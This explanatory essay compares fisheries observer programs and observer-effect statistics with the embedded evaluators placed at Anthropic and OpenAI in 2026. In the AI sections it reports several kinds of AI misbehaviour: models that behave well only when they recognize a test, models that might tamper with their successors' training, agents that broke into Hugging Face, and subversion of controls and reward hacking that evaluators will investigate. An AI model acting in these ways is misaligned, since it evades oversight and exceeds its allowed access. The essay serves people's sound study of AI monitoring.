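# What fisheries observer programs teach about embedding independent monitors inside AI labs

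## What fisheries observers and embedded AI evaluators do

A fisheries observer is an independent person who sails on a commercial fishing vessel, or works in a fish processing plant, and records what the crew catches, what it throws back and, in many programs, which rules it breaks. Governments have placed observers on vessels for decades because much of what fishery managers need to know about happens out of sight of land. An embedded monitor does comparable work inside a company that develops artificial intelligence, assessing its models and conduct as an outsider with some of the access that staff have. The companies call this person an "embedded evaluator" or "embedded assessor". The job dates from autumn 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each agreed to let outsiders in.

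Fisheries observers and embedded AI evaluators address the same problem. The people who know most about the activity have an interest in how it looks to outsiders, and much of the evidence is gone or out of reach by the time the product reaches the public. Fisheries agencies have had a long time to learn what happens when they place an observer, often alone, among the people whose work the observer records, while AI developers and their evaluators have had a few months.

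### A trip at sea

Most observers have studied biology or a related science. A program trains them to identify species, take samples and survive an accident at sea, and then assigns them to vessels. Where only some trips carry an observer, the vessel's owner tells the program about a planned trip and the program decides whether to send someone. The observer travels to the port, sometimes waits there for days while weather or repairs delay the trip, and checks the life raft, survival suits and emergency beacon before going aboard. In the United States, an observer who finds this equipment missing or out of date can decline to sail. Trips last from a day to three months.

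On a trawler, the observer gets a bunk and agrees with the skipper on a place on deck to sort fish without blocking the crew. When the crew hauls the net, the observer records the position, time, depth and type of gear, estimates the weight of the whole haul, and fills a few baskets from it before the crew starts picking out the valuable fish. The observer follows a fixed or random scheme to choose which part of the haul to sample, since a person choosing by eye tends to pick large or unusual fish. The observer then sorts the sample by species, weighs it, measures some of the fish and may remove their ear bones, whose growth rings show a fish's age. The observer separately records any seabirds, turtles and marine mammals caught in the gear. On a vessel that fishes around the clock, nobody can attend every haul, so the observer also uses the scheme to determine which hauls to skip for sleep.

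After that the observer watches what the crew keeps and what it throws back. The fish thrown back, called discards, are the main reason the job exists. A crew may discard fish because they are under the legal size, because the vessel has used up its quota for that species, or because they would sell for too little to be worth keeping on ice. Many are dead or dying when they go back in the water. But they never appear in landing records, the weights that buyers and officials record at the dock, so a scientist who adds up landings will underestimate how many fish the fleet has killed. Bycatch, meaning animals that the crew caught without targeting them, raises the same problem whenever the crew has no reason to bring it home, as with a drowned turtle that won't be sold.

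An observer is often the only source independent of the fishermen for information on bycatch, the full composition of a catch and how a crew rigs its gear. Skippers keep logbooks, and some record their discards honestly. But a skipper whose season will end once the fleet's bycatch reaches a limit has a reason to under-report it, and someone reading the logbook ashore has little to check it against.

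The step from a few baskets to an estimate takes simple arithmetic. If a haul weighs 12,000 kilograms and the observer's 300-kilogram sample contains 9 kilograms of undersized cod that the crew will discard, the estimate for the haul is

(9 / 300) × 12,000 = 360 kilograms.

Scientists ashore then repeat the step for the fleet. If crews on observed trips discard 40 kilograms of cod for every tonne of fish they land, and the whole fleet lands 5,000 tonnes, the scientists estimate that the fleet discarded 200 tonnes of cod. Most of that figure comes from trips without an observer, so it is accurate only to the extent that crews behave the same way on those trips as on observed ones.

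Alongside the sampling, many observers record apparent violations, such as using a net with too fine a mesh, fishing in a closed area, or pumping waste oil overboard. They write down each event with its time and position and hand over the record on land. They cannot arrest anyone or order the skipper to stop.

After a trip, program staff hold a debriefing, where they interview the observer and check the data. They go through the forms, ask about anything unusual, and record violations, safety problems and any hardship the observer went through on board. They correct errors while the observer still remembers the trip. The data then enter the regional agency's database. Managers use them to track catches against quotas, and scientists use them to estimate the size of fish stocks.

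### Employers and purposes

Some governments employ observers directly, while others leave the hiring to contractors. In the United States, the fisheries service of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency, sets standards for the programs and uses the data, while private firms such as Saltwater Inc. and Alaskan Observers supply the observers. On the high seas, which no single state governs, the requirement to carry an observer often comes from a regional fisheries management organization (RFMO), a treaty body through which states manage fishing there. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission runs its own observer program for large tuna vessels in the eastern Pacific, alongside its member states' programs. The equivalent commission for the western and central Pacific mostly relies on observers from national programs that it has authorized.

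Few people work as fisheries observers. The United States has somewhat under a thousand in a typical year, and the worldwide total is a few thousand by rough estimates.

Observers' duties vary by program. A scientific observer collects data for estimates of catch, bycatch and stock size. A compliance observer checks whether the vessel follows the rules, for instance by comparing its logbook with what the crew hauled, or by watching a transshipment, the transfer of fish from one vessel to another at sea. In many programs, one person does both. Neither role makes the observer an inspector, an official with legal power to enforce the rules who may board a vessel, look it over and leave.

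Science and enforcement require observers to work differently. Science needs typical hauls, so a scientific observer follows the sampling scheme even when something more interesting is happening elsewhere on deck, while an observer looking for violations would go and look. A scientific observer also needs space, time and some help with heavy baskets, and gets these more easily if the skipper expects no prosecution to result. For this reason, some scientific programs that rely on skippers to invite them aboard avoid close ties with enforcement. An observer who does both jobs may have to report the same crew they rely on for help.

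### Outsiders at Anthropic and OpenAI

An AI developer trains a model over weeks or months and saves copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. Staff test these checkpoints, alter the training, and use some versions inside the company before releasing any to the public. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo studies whether AI models deceive their developers and work against them.

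Apollo gives three arguments against late testing. First, some of the worst dangers may come from models used inside the company long before release, which might, for example, tamper with the training of their successors. Second, the risk depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs, and testing the model alone can't establish that. Third, models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so their good behavior in tests is hard to interpret. As an example, Apollo cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used repository of open AI models. Apollo says that the problem arose much earlier in development and that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it.

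Testing a released model is like inspecting a landed catch. An inspector at the dock can weigh the fish in the hold but learns nothing about the ones thrown overboard. Similarly, a tester who has only the final checkpoint can't see what earlier versions did in training, or what warnings staff saw and set aside. But a developer usually keeps logs of its training runs, whereas a discarded fish is gone for good. The evaluator's difficulty is getting access to the evidence, which requires someone inside the lab.

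On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let in such evaluators in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The same week, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Amodei wanted all the leading AI companies to let in outside evaluators for good, with access like an employee's, so that they could check how the company handles safety and report anything that goes wrong. This was the first step of a plan to slow AI development, to be followed by common safety standards among companies in democratic countries and then agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's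 own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a matching pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, dates it to the same day and describes it as a response to Anthropic's. Altman used the phrase "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

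On September 18, Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty is to evaluate models, red-team them (attack them to find weaknesses), assess their alignment (whether they pursue what their developers intend), and test the safeguards around them. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years, and that many details of how embedded evaluation would operate were still open. Anthropic pays for the work, though it considers this arrangement inferior to pooled or government funding, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

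The second arrangement looks more like placing an observer aboard a fishing vessel. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members, who work on the company's premises. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic also listed SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, among its evaluators, and said that it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic had by then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in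 which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Three weeks later METR published two documents from what it calls a high-access assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how far AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic removed much of the underlying evidence before publication. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) resembles a check of a skipper's logbook. METR compared a section of the company's August report with a private version and other internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it also reported the kind of disagreement a fisheries agency hopes to hear about from its observers, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own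 early warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangements followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research has the most clearly defined stay. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on either. It will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

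METR is planning two assessments at OpenAI. The first concerns misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. METR will be able to sample checkpoints from the run, read records of what the model did in training, and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. The second assessment would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems, but the agreement for it is still preliminary, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the company's announcement.

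Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. It will study the tests OpenAI runs after the main phase of training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does not give the size of the team, but it says that Transluce takes no payment and that the two organizations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. It also says that the access is not comparable to an employee's, and researchers who spoke to NPR said much the same of the whole program.

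Goodfire's role differs from the others'. It specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it computes, and its researchers will use that to monitor and debug training runs. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own research staff, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz said this seemed a lot like contract work, but he welcomed it. Goodfire is more like an engineer whom a boat's owner invites aboard to improve the nets than a fisheries observer.

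The other evaluators mix science and compliance much as observers do. METR's study of research speed estimates a quantity, so its author would want to look at typical projects. A search for hidden failures in a training run is closer to compliance work, where the worst episode matters more than the average one. Anthropic expects the same embedded evaluators to do both. They are to follow how models develop in training, find the company's blind spots, verify that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. They will need explanations from the researchers and engineers whose decisions they may criticize.

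METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI total only twelve people so far. A fisheries observer moves from vessel to vessel and may see a dozen crews in a year, whereas Amodei promised a permanent presence at a single company, which is more like posting an observer in a processing plant. METR is at both companies, so in that respect it resembles a contractor that supplies observers to several owners.

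### How the parts correspond

Most parts of the two systems match fairly easily. The hardest to match is the public agency ashore, which receives an observer's records and can debrief the observer, compare vessels and change the rules of the fishery. An embedded evaluator reports first to the organization that sent them. At OpenAI, Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is part of the company's own governance structure. Anthropic wrote in September that no common standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

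| At sea | At an AI developer | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel and skipper | Developer and its management | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Trip | Training run, or a period of internal use | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Observer | Embedded monitor | Apollo Research's team of six |
| Landed catch | Released model | A final checkpoint |
| Discards | Behavior and warnings that the released model does not reveal | The early origins of the Hugging Face incident |
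| Skipper's logbook | The developer's own tests and risk reports | Anthropic's August risk report |
| Agency ashore | The evaluator's own organization, sometimes with a board committee | METR; the Safety and Security Committee |

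## How fishing vessels change when an observer is aboard

Estimates of a fleet's discards are reliable only if the observed trips resemble the rest. Observed trips may differ for two reasons, and Duarte and Cadrin (2024) give examples of both in *Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data*. An observer effect is a change in what the crew does because an observer is aboard, such as when a captain heads for an area with less bycatch. A deployment effect is a distortion that arises because the observed trips were not typical of the fleet to begin with, even if no captain changes anything. This happens when a program sends most of its observers to large boats on long offshore trips and few to small boats that return the same day.

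Observing more trips of the same kind removes neither bias. A program can deal with a deployment effect by choosing trips at random or by calculating separate estimates for large and small boats. Neither method removes an observer effect, because all observer data come from trips with an observer aboard. In *Beyond the observer's gaze*, Duarte (2026) compared several ways of estimating catch and discards in New England and found that some stayed fairly accurate despite deployment effects, but that observer effects caused larger errors. If crews only threw back a smaller share of their catch when watched, estimates of total catch stayed roughly right, but every method underestimated discards. If crews fished in different places or with different gear, the estimates of total catch were wrong too.

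### Why a crew might fish differently

Demarest (2019) lists five reasons in *Evaluating the Observer Effect for the Northeast U.S. Groundfish Fishery*, a draft paper in the appendices to the New England Fishery Management Council's *Amendment 23 to the Northeast Multispecies Fishery Management Plan* (2020). Groundfish are species that live near the seabed, such as cod, haddock and flounder.

Some of the reasons vessels change are innocent. People act differently when someone watches them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. An observer also adds expense and inconvenience. The crew handles fish more slowly and carries extra food, so the captain may go home early. A shorter trip can distort the discard rate even if nobody meant to hide anything.

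The other reasons involve deliberate choices. A captain can avoid places and seasons with many undersized fish, which keeps discards low but usually means a smaller catch to sell. In New England, captains also pool their quotas in cooperatives called sectors. Managers apply the discard rate from a sector's observed trips to its unobserved ones, so a crew that discards heavily in front of an observer increases the estimated discards counted against the quota it shares with other members.

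The last reason is the quota. New England's rules require crews to keep every legal-sized fish of the regulated species that have quotas, and each pound landed uses up quota that the owner may have to lease from someone else. In 2010, according to figures in the Council's appendices, witch flounder sold for an average of $2.45 a pound and the quota to cover it cost $1.49, so landing the fish still paid. But *Scientific and Statistical Committee Sub-Panel Peer Review Report* (Holland, Kerr and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed this work for the Council, says that for some stocks of cod and yellowtail flounder, in some years, some of the fleet's trips would have made more money by dumping the fish. A crew that wants to dump legal-sized fish needs an unobserved trip. Federal enforcement officers handled only twelve cases of unlawful discarding in the 2017 and 2018 fishing years. Observers had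 reported eight of them, and the officers had found one themselves.

Curtis (2010), in *Probing past precision*, pointed out that when coverage is low, a fleet may be able to afford to fish differently when observers are aboard. Suppose a vessel makes 50 trips a year, ten of them with an observer, and the captain gives up 10 percent of the revenue on those ten trips to keep discards down. That costs the vessel 2 percent of its yearly revenue, and the lower discard rate recorded on those trips is also applied to the 40 unobserved trips. With observers on 40 of the 50 trips, giving up the same share of revenue on each observed trip would cost 8 percent and lower the discard estimates for only ten unobserved trips.

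If a captain fishes differently when an observer is aboard, scientists' discard estimates will be wrong whether or not the captain meant to mislead them. The captain's intent matters more when choosing a fix. If crews shorten observed trips because observers are expensive, a program can pay for the observer's food and the lost time, but that would do little about a captain who avoids cod when an observer is aboard.

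### How researchers look for the effect

Nobody can see what a crew would have done without the observer. A workshop of the National Observer Program, which brings together observer programs across the United States, called this the hardest source of bias to address and concluded that the only way to assess it was to compare trips with and without observers. Researchers mostly compare what they can measure on both kinds of trip, such as trip length and the weight of fish landed. They can't compare discards directly, because discards on unobserved trips are unknown.

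The simplest method is to compare the average landings of all observed trips with those of all unobserved trips and test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. A t-test does this by dividing the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample. An F-test compares the variances, meaning how widely landings are scattered around each average. The variance can shift even if the average doesn't, for instance if crews stick to safe, familiar grounds when an observer is aboard.

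Both tests go wrong if observers sail more often with some vessels than with others. Take an invented fleet of two boats that make ten trips each. The large one lands 10 tonnes a trip and the small one lands 2. Observers join eight of the large boat's trips and two of the small boat's. Nobody changes anything, yet the averages are

observed: (8 × 10 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 8.4 tonnes

unobserved: (2 × 10 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 3.6 tonnes.

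A researcher could easily conclude that crews fish harder when someone is watching. If both boats instead land 20 percent less with an observer aboard, the observed average falls to 6.7 tonnes. That is still far above 3.6, so the comparison still shows higher landings with an observer, even though having one aboard reduced them.

A mixed model avoids this by giving each vessel its own baseline. In the version that Duarte and Cadrin used,

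log(landings) = β₀ + β₁X + u + ε.

Here X is 1 if the trip had an observer and 0 if it didn't, u is how much that vessel usually differs from the fleet, and ε is the leftover variation from trip to trip. The effect of the large boat's size goes into u, so β₁ measures only the change associated with the observer. Because the model works in logarithms, the percentage change is exp(β₁) − 1, which correctly gives −20 percent for the two boats. The researcher then refits the model without the observer term and compares the two fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that penalizes a model for each extra term. If leaving out the term worsens the score by more than 2 points, the researcher concludes there is an observer effect.

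The third method, the triplet test, compares trips that are close together in time. Benoît and Allard (2009) developed it to find out whether observers' records could support conclusions about a whole fleet's catch. It uses runs of three consecutive trips by the same vessel. In some runs, an observed trip sits between two unobserved ones (U-O-U). In others, all three are unobserved (U-U-U). For each run, the researcher subtracts the landings of a randomly chosen neighboring trip from those of the middle trip, then divides the difference by the vessel's average landings on unobserved trips. Trips by the same vessel always differ somewhat, and the U-U-U runs show how much they differ when no observer is involved.

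Here is the calculation for an invented trawler that lands an average of 2,000 kilograms of groundfish on its unobserved trips.

| Run | Middle trip (kg) | Neighbor (kg) | Difference (kg) | Share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-O-U | 1,800 | 2,100 | −300 | −15% |
| U-O-U | 1,700 | 1,900 | −200 | −10% |
| U-O-U | 2,150 | 2,050 | +100 | +5% |
| U-U-U | 2,000 | 2,040 | −40 | −2% |
| U-U-U | 2,200 | 1,900 | +300 | +15% |
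| U-U-U | 1,960 | 1,900 | +60 | +3% |

The median difference is −10 percent for runs with an observer and +3 percent for runs without one. The estimated observer effect is therefore a drop in landings equal to 13 percent of the vessel's average (−10 − 3 = −13).

Three runs of each kind are too few to prove much. To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher uses a bootstrap, drawing three differences at random from each group, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the effect many times. In this example, about one draw in five shows no drop, so the trawler may just have had a couple of poor trips. Researchers pool many vessels to get a firmer answer. They can also compare the whole distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between the cumulative shares. Two of the three observed differences are −10 percent or lower and none of the unobserved ones are, so the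 gap here is two thirds.

### Dolphins and tuna in the eastern Pacific

One of the earliest studies used none of these methods because there were no usable data from unobserved trips. Since the late 1950s, fishermen in the eastern tropical Pacific had found yellowfin tuna by looking for the dolphins that swim above them. They set a net around both, then released the dolphins and kept the tuna. Some dolphins got tangled and died. The US National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) estimated these deaths from observers' counts, and US vessels had to stop setting nets around a dolphin population for the rest of the year once deaths passed an annual limit.

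*Observer Effect on Incidental Dolphin Mortality* (Wahlen and Smith, 1985) compared two kinds of observers, one of which captains had more reason to fear. NMFS could use its own observers' records to prosecute a captain who failed to release live dolphins, until a court order stopped this in March 1981. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission also placed observers on US vessels, and NMFS had never used their records for prosecutions. Captains knew which kind they had because officials explained the purpose of the data at a meeting before each trip. Observers were assigned to vessels almost at random.

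Wahlen and Smith measured the share of net sets in which no dolphin died. Between 1979 and March 1981, that share was 71 percent with NMFS observers aboard and 65 percent with the Commission's. After the court order, it fell to 58 percent for NMFS and 62 percent for the Commission. They also split the data by area and season, since both affect how many dolphins die. Using data going back to 1978, they found that the NMFS share fell significantly after the order in four of the five combinations with enough data. The Commission's share showed no significant change overall, which makes it hard to attribute the NMFS decline to different fishing conditions.

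Captains probably took more time and trouble to release dolphins when the person counting the animals could help prosecute the captain. Sets with one to nine deaths became rarer, and sets with none became more common. When dozens of dolphins died in a set, it was usually after something like a mechanical failure, which a careful captain could do less about.

If purpose were all that mattered, the two kinds of observer should have recorded the same thing after March 1981. They roughly did in five of the six combinations, but in the northern inshore area between January and March, the Commission's observers recorded no deaths in 71 percent of sets and the NMFS observers in only 56 percent. Wahlen and Smith could not say whether this was chance or a real difference between the observers. The averages are not much help either, because a few sets with very many deaths dominate them. In one set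 with an NMFS observer aboard, 854 dolphins died. Before the court order, NMFS observers recorded slightly more deaths per set than the Commission's, 2.87 against 2.75, despite having more sets with none.

The study also gives no figure for the size of the observer effect. Even the less threatening observers collected data that could lead to the fishery's closure, so captains presumably behaved better for them than they did with no observer aboard. Smith had earlier suggested that the effect was large, based on the records of a crew member who secretly counted dolphin deaths. But Wahlen and Smith found a few cases where the same captain's death rates differed just as much between two trips that both had NMFS observers, and the secret count covered too little fishing to settle the question. Wahlen and Smith did conclude that official estimates of dolphin deaths were too low.

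This is the most relevant of the fisheries studies for anyone who gives a monitor both scientific and compliance duties. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are to have both. Fear of prosecution probably saved some dolphins, but it also made the observed trips less like the unobserved ones. If the result carries over, Anthropic will be more careful around its evaluators than around people who only take measurements, and the evaluators' findings will reflect its ordinary conduct less accurately.

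### New Zealand, Canada and Alaska

An observer can also change what a crew writes down. *Observer effect on fisher bycatch reports* (Burns and Kerr, 2008) studied longline vessels that catch ling, an eel-like fish, off New Zealand. It tested whether an observer's presence affected which bycatch species fishermen reported and how much spiny dogfish, a small shark, they reported by weight. It found that misreporting was common and could cause serious errors in estimates of the total catch. According to *Closing our eyes to unreported dumped bycatch from data* (Bess, 2016), research in New Zealand and elsewhere shows that vessels with observers report more bycatch than nearby vessels without them.

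This is much more likely to mean that crews report more honestly when watched than that they fish more carelessly. Comparing logbooks can't separate the two explanations, which is a reason to use landings, since a buyer ashore weighs those. But landings are ambiguous too. With an observer aboard, a crew may land less because it fished less or avoided certain grounds, or more because it couldn't dump legal fish. If some crews land less and others land more, the average may barely change.

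Benoît and Allard applied their triplet test to Canadian fisheries in which observers covered about 6 percent of trips. They found a significant observer effect in every fishery they reported on. They also found a deployment effect, in that observers went disproportionately to trips with higher catches. Duarte and Cadrin think the true observer effects were probably larger than the reported medians, because their simulations showed that the test underestimates observer effects and misses small ones at such low coverage.

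Results from Alaska are more mixed. For about 40 years, worries about bias in data from its observer program, one of the largest in the world, rested on little more than anecdotes. Captains could decide, within limits, when and where to carry an observer, and they had a reason to choose carefully because managers applied bycatch rates from observed trips to the catch from unobserved ones. After database changes in 2008 made it possible to match landing reports to observed trips, Faunce and Barbeaux (2011), in *The frequency and quantity of Alaskan groundfish catcher-vessel landings*, looked for both kinds of bias. The share of landings from observed trips differed significantly from what they expected, which is evidence of a deployment effect. Using mixed models, they also found an observer effect in two of the five fisheries they examined.

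The other three fisheries may still have had a smaller observer effect, since Duarte and Cadrin's simulations suggest that this method detects only moderate or large ones. The simulations also suggest that uneven deployment probably didn't cause the two positive results. To address the deployment problem, NMFS proposed *Groundfish Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone off Alaska*, a rule under which the agency, instead of the captains, would decide when and where observers sailed, although captains could still fish differently when an observer was aboard.

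### New England's groundfish fleet

The most detailed results come from New England, where observers sailed on between 10 and 35 percent of groundfish trips in a typical year. Demarest applied the triplet test to fishing years 2007 to 2018, using trips no more than 45 days apart to avoid mistaking seasonal changes for changes in behavior. The sector system, with its tradeable quotas, began in 2010, so the data cover the three years before it and its first nine years.

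The table shows the median change on trawlers when an observer was aboard. An asterisk means the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, did not include zero.

| Fishing years | Trip duration | Groundfish landed | All fish landed | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | −0.9% | −0.6% | −2.2%* | −2.6%* |
| 2010–2012 | −3.2%* | −9.3%* | −7.2%* | −6.6%* |
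| 2013–2015 | −3.8%* | −8.6%* | −9.2%* | −5.7%* |
| 2016–2018 | −2.7%* | −4.1%* | −6.9%* | −3.5%* |

Trawlers landed less groundfish and made shorter trips with an observer aboard, but these differences were statistically clear only after 2010. Demarest connects this to quotas, which gave captains a stronger reason to avoid some species in front of an observer. In 2010–2012 and 2013–2015, observed trawlers also landed a mix of fish that used up about 4 percent less quota by value. That difference had disappeared by 2016–2018.

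Gillnet vessels, which leave nets standing in the water and return to haul them, also made shorter trips and earned less with an observer aboard, and they already did so before 2010. But in the most recent period, the fish they landed on observed trips used 17 percent more quota by value than the fish they landed on other trips, which looks like the opposite of the trawlers' response. The reviewers' report suggests a reason. A trawler's captain who learns that an observer is coming can tow the net somewhere else. A gillnetter's nets are often already in the water, so the captain has less scope to avoid cod and has to keep any legal cod that come up. If so, part of the extra 17 percent is fish that crews would otherwise have thrown back. The data can't confirm this, because nobody recorded what crews threw overboard on unobserved trips.

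Across both gears, 31 of roughly 60 comparisons were statistically significant, compared with about three expected by chance alone. Even so, Holland and colleagues had two substantial criticisms. Demarest had left some of the measures he analyzed out of the paper, mainly because they showed no significant difference. One of the omitted measures was an index of how concentrated the catch was in a few species, which the reviewers wanted to see because a captain avoiding bycatch might well change it.

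The reviewers also criticized the lack of adjustment for trip length, since a shorter trip will bring in less fish and less money even if the crew fishes the same way. The adjustment has to account for the time a vessel spends traveling. Suppose a trawler spends 24 hours of a 72-hour trip getting to the fishing grounds and back. If the trip is 2.7 percent shorter and travel time stays the same, the crew loses about two of its 48 hours of fishing, or about 4 percent of its fishing time. In 2016–2018, observed trips were 2.7 percent shorter and total landings fell by 6.9 percent. With the hours in this example, the shorter trip would explain more than half of that fall. Something else, such as a change in where the crew fished, would have to explain the rest.

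The same panel reviewed a different approach, in which analysts used observed trips in the Gulf of Maine to build a model that predicts a trip's cod catch from its location, season, length, vessel size and total catch. For unobserved trips, the model's predictions differed from the official figures in ways that suggested some catch had gone unreported. The predictions are probably too low if crews avoid cod when watched, because the model then learns from trips with unusually little cod. The panel also noticed that the model was flawed because one of its inputs, total catch, included the cod it was meant to predict.

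Holland and colleagues concluded that the analyses together disproved the idea that observers made no difference, and that discards on unobserved trips were probably higher than the official estimates. They added that none of the analyses, as they stood, measured how much higher. The Council has since raised its monitoring target to 100 percent of trips.

### How far to trust the tests

Nobody knows the true size of the observer effect in real data, so nobody can check a test's result against it. Duarte and Cadrin therefore simulated a fishery with an observer effect of known size. They gave each of 100 simulated vessels its own typical landings, variability and chance of landing no groundfish, modeled on New England trawlers in the year from April 2018. They marked between 5 and 85 percent of trips as observed and cut the landings on those trips by 0 to 50 percent. For each combination of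 the two percentages, they ran the tests on 500 simulated datasets.

They also repeated everything with a deployment effect. They first sent observers to the vessels with the highest landings at twice the average rate and almost never to those with the lowest landings, then did the reverse. The table gives the smallest observer effect that each method detected at least three times out of four under the best conditions.

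| Method | Smallest effect reliably found | Coverage where it works best | With a deployment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing means and variances | 25% | 25–75% | Mostly false alarms |
| Mixed model | 22% | 25–65% | Slightly weaker |
| Triplet test | 12% | 15–55% | Still tells the two effects apart |

These figures are optimistic because every simulated vessel reacted by the same percentage on every observed trip. Real captains vary, and some may react only when their quota is running low or when they don't know the observer.

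Comparing means was the least reliable method. When the simulation contained a deployment effect but no observer effect, the t-test and F-test gave a positive result at least 75 percent of the time. When observers favored high-catch vessels and coverage was 15 percent, the t-test became less likely to give a positive result as crews reacted more strongly. It was positive in nearly every run if crews cut their landings by 10 percent, but in fewer than one run in ten if they cut them by half. The observed boats normally landed more than average but landed less with an observer aboard, so the two differences cancelled out. Duarte and Cadrin therefore distrust the reassuring results in some older studies that compared averages at low coverage, including those of Rago and colleagues (2005) in the northeastern United States. The observer effects there may have been small, or a deployment effect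 may have hidden them.

The mixed model was the steadiest method, but at the lowest coverage it could not reliably detect an effect smaller than 45 percent. The triplet test was the most sensitive, but it consistently underestimated the size of effects and gave confidence intervals that were too narrow. Duarte and Cadrin's simulations suggest that a constant 10 percent drop in groundfish landings could have produced the medians Demarest found for trawlers in all four periods. The apparent jump after 2010 may therefore be partly due to the larger share of observed trips, which made an existing effect easier to detect. Quotas could still have strengthened the effect, but the medians alone don't show that they did.

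Triplet tests fail when coverage gets above about 60 percent, because they run out of comparisons. An observed trip counts only if the trips before and after it were both unobserved. If a program picks trips at random and covers a share c of them, the chance of this is (1 − c)². At 20 percent coverage, 64 percent of observed trips qualify. At 60 percent coverage, 16 percent do, and at 85 percent only about 2 percent. Triplets of unobserved trips disappear even faster. The test also drops vessels with fewer than three usable triplets, so at 85 percent coverage Duarte and Cadrin had less than 1 percent of the observed trips left to analyze, from 9 percent of the vessels. The test then missed even a halving of landings more than half the time. Its median version also gave false alarms in 11 to 18 percent of runs that had no observer effect.

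An agency could easily misread a test for observer effects. Duarte and Cadrin imagine one that finds a 30 percent effect in a year with 30 percent coverage, and raises coverage to 70 percent. The next year's test finds no effect, and the agency concludes that it has solved the problem, even though vessels still behave differently on the 30 percent of trips without observers. If a monitor were always present at an AI company, the test would be impossible because there would be no unobserved periods for comparison. In fishing, Duarte's later work looks at combining observers with a reference fleet, a group of vessels that carry cameras or take part in research and have less reason to change their habits on observed trips.

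Finally, Duarte and Cadrin ran the tests on the real landings of New England trawlers from April 2018 to March 2019, when observers covered 14 percent of trips. The results contradicted each other. On average, observed trips landed 15 percent more groundfish than unobserved trips, but the difference was not significant. In the mixed model, they landed 38 percent less, with a range of 21 to 51 percent, and the difference was highly significant. The triplet test gave a median difference of zero. Its Kolmogorov-Smirnov version was not significant either, but the test picks neighboring trips at random, and when Duarte and Cadrin repeated it 500 times on the same data, 42 percent of the repeats were significant.

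Duarte and Cadrin offer one explanation that could fit all of these results, though they say others are possible. Observers may have gone more often to vessels with large catches, which would raise the observed average. Those vessels may also have landed much less than usual when observed, which would produce the mixed model's 38 percent. Because these vessels carried observers so often, many of their observed trips would have been back to back, and the triplet test would have excluded those trips and kept the trips of vessels that hardly reacted. Duarte and Cadrin advise running all five tests and working out why the results differ.

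## How an AI developer can shape what monitors see

A trawler's captain can avoid certain grounds when an observer is aboard, but the observer is still on deck when the net comes up. An evaluator inside an AI company sees only the models, records and people that the company makes available. This gives the company two ways to influence the findings. Its staff can work more carefully while evaluators are around (an observer effect), or the company can steer evaluators toward atypical work (a deployment effect).

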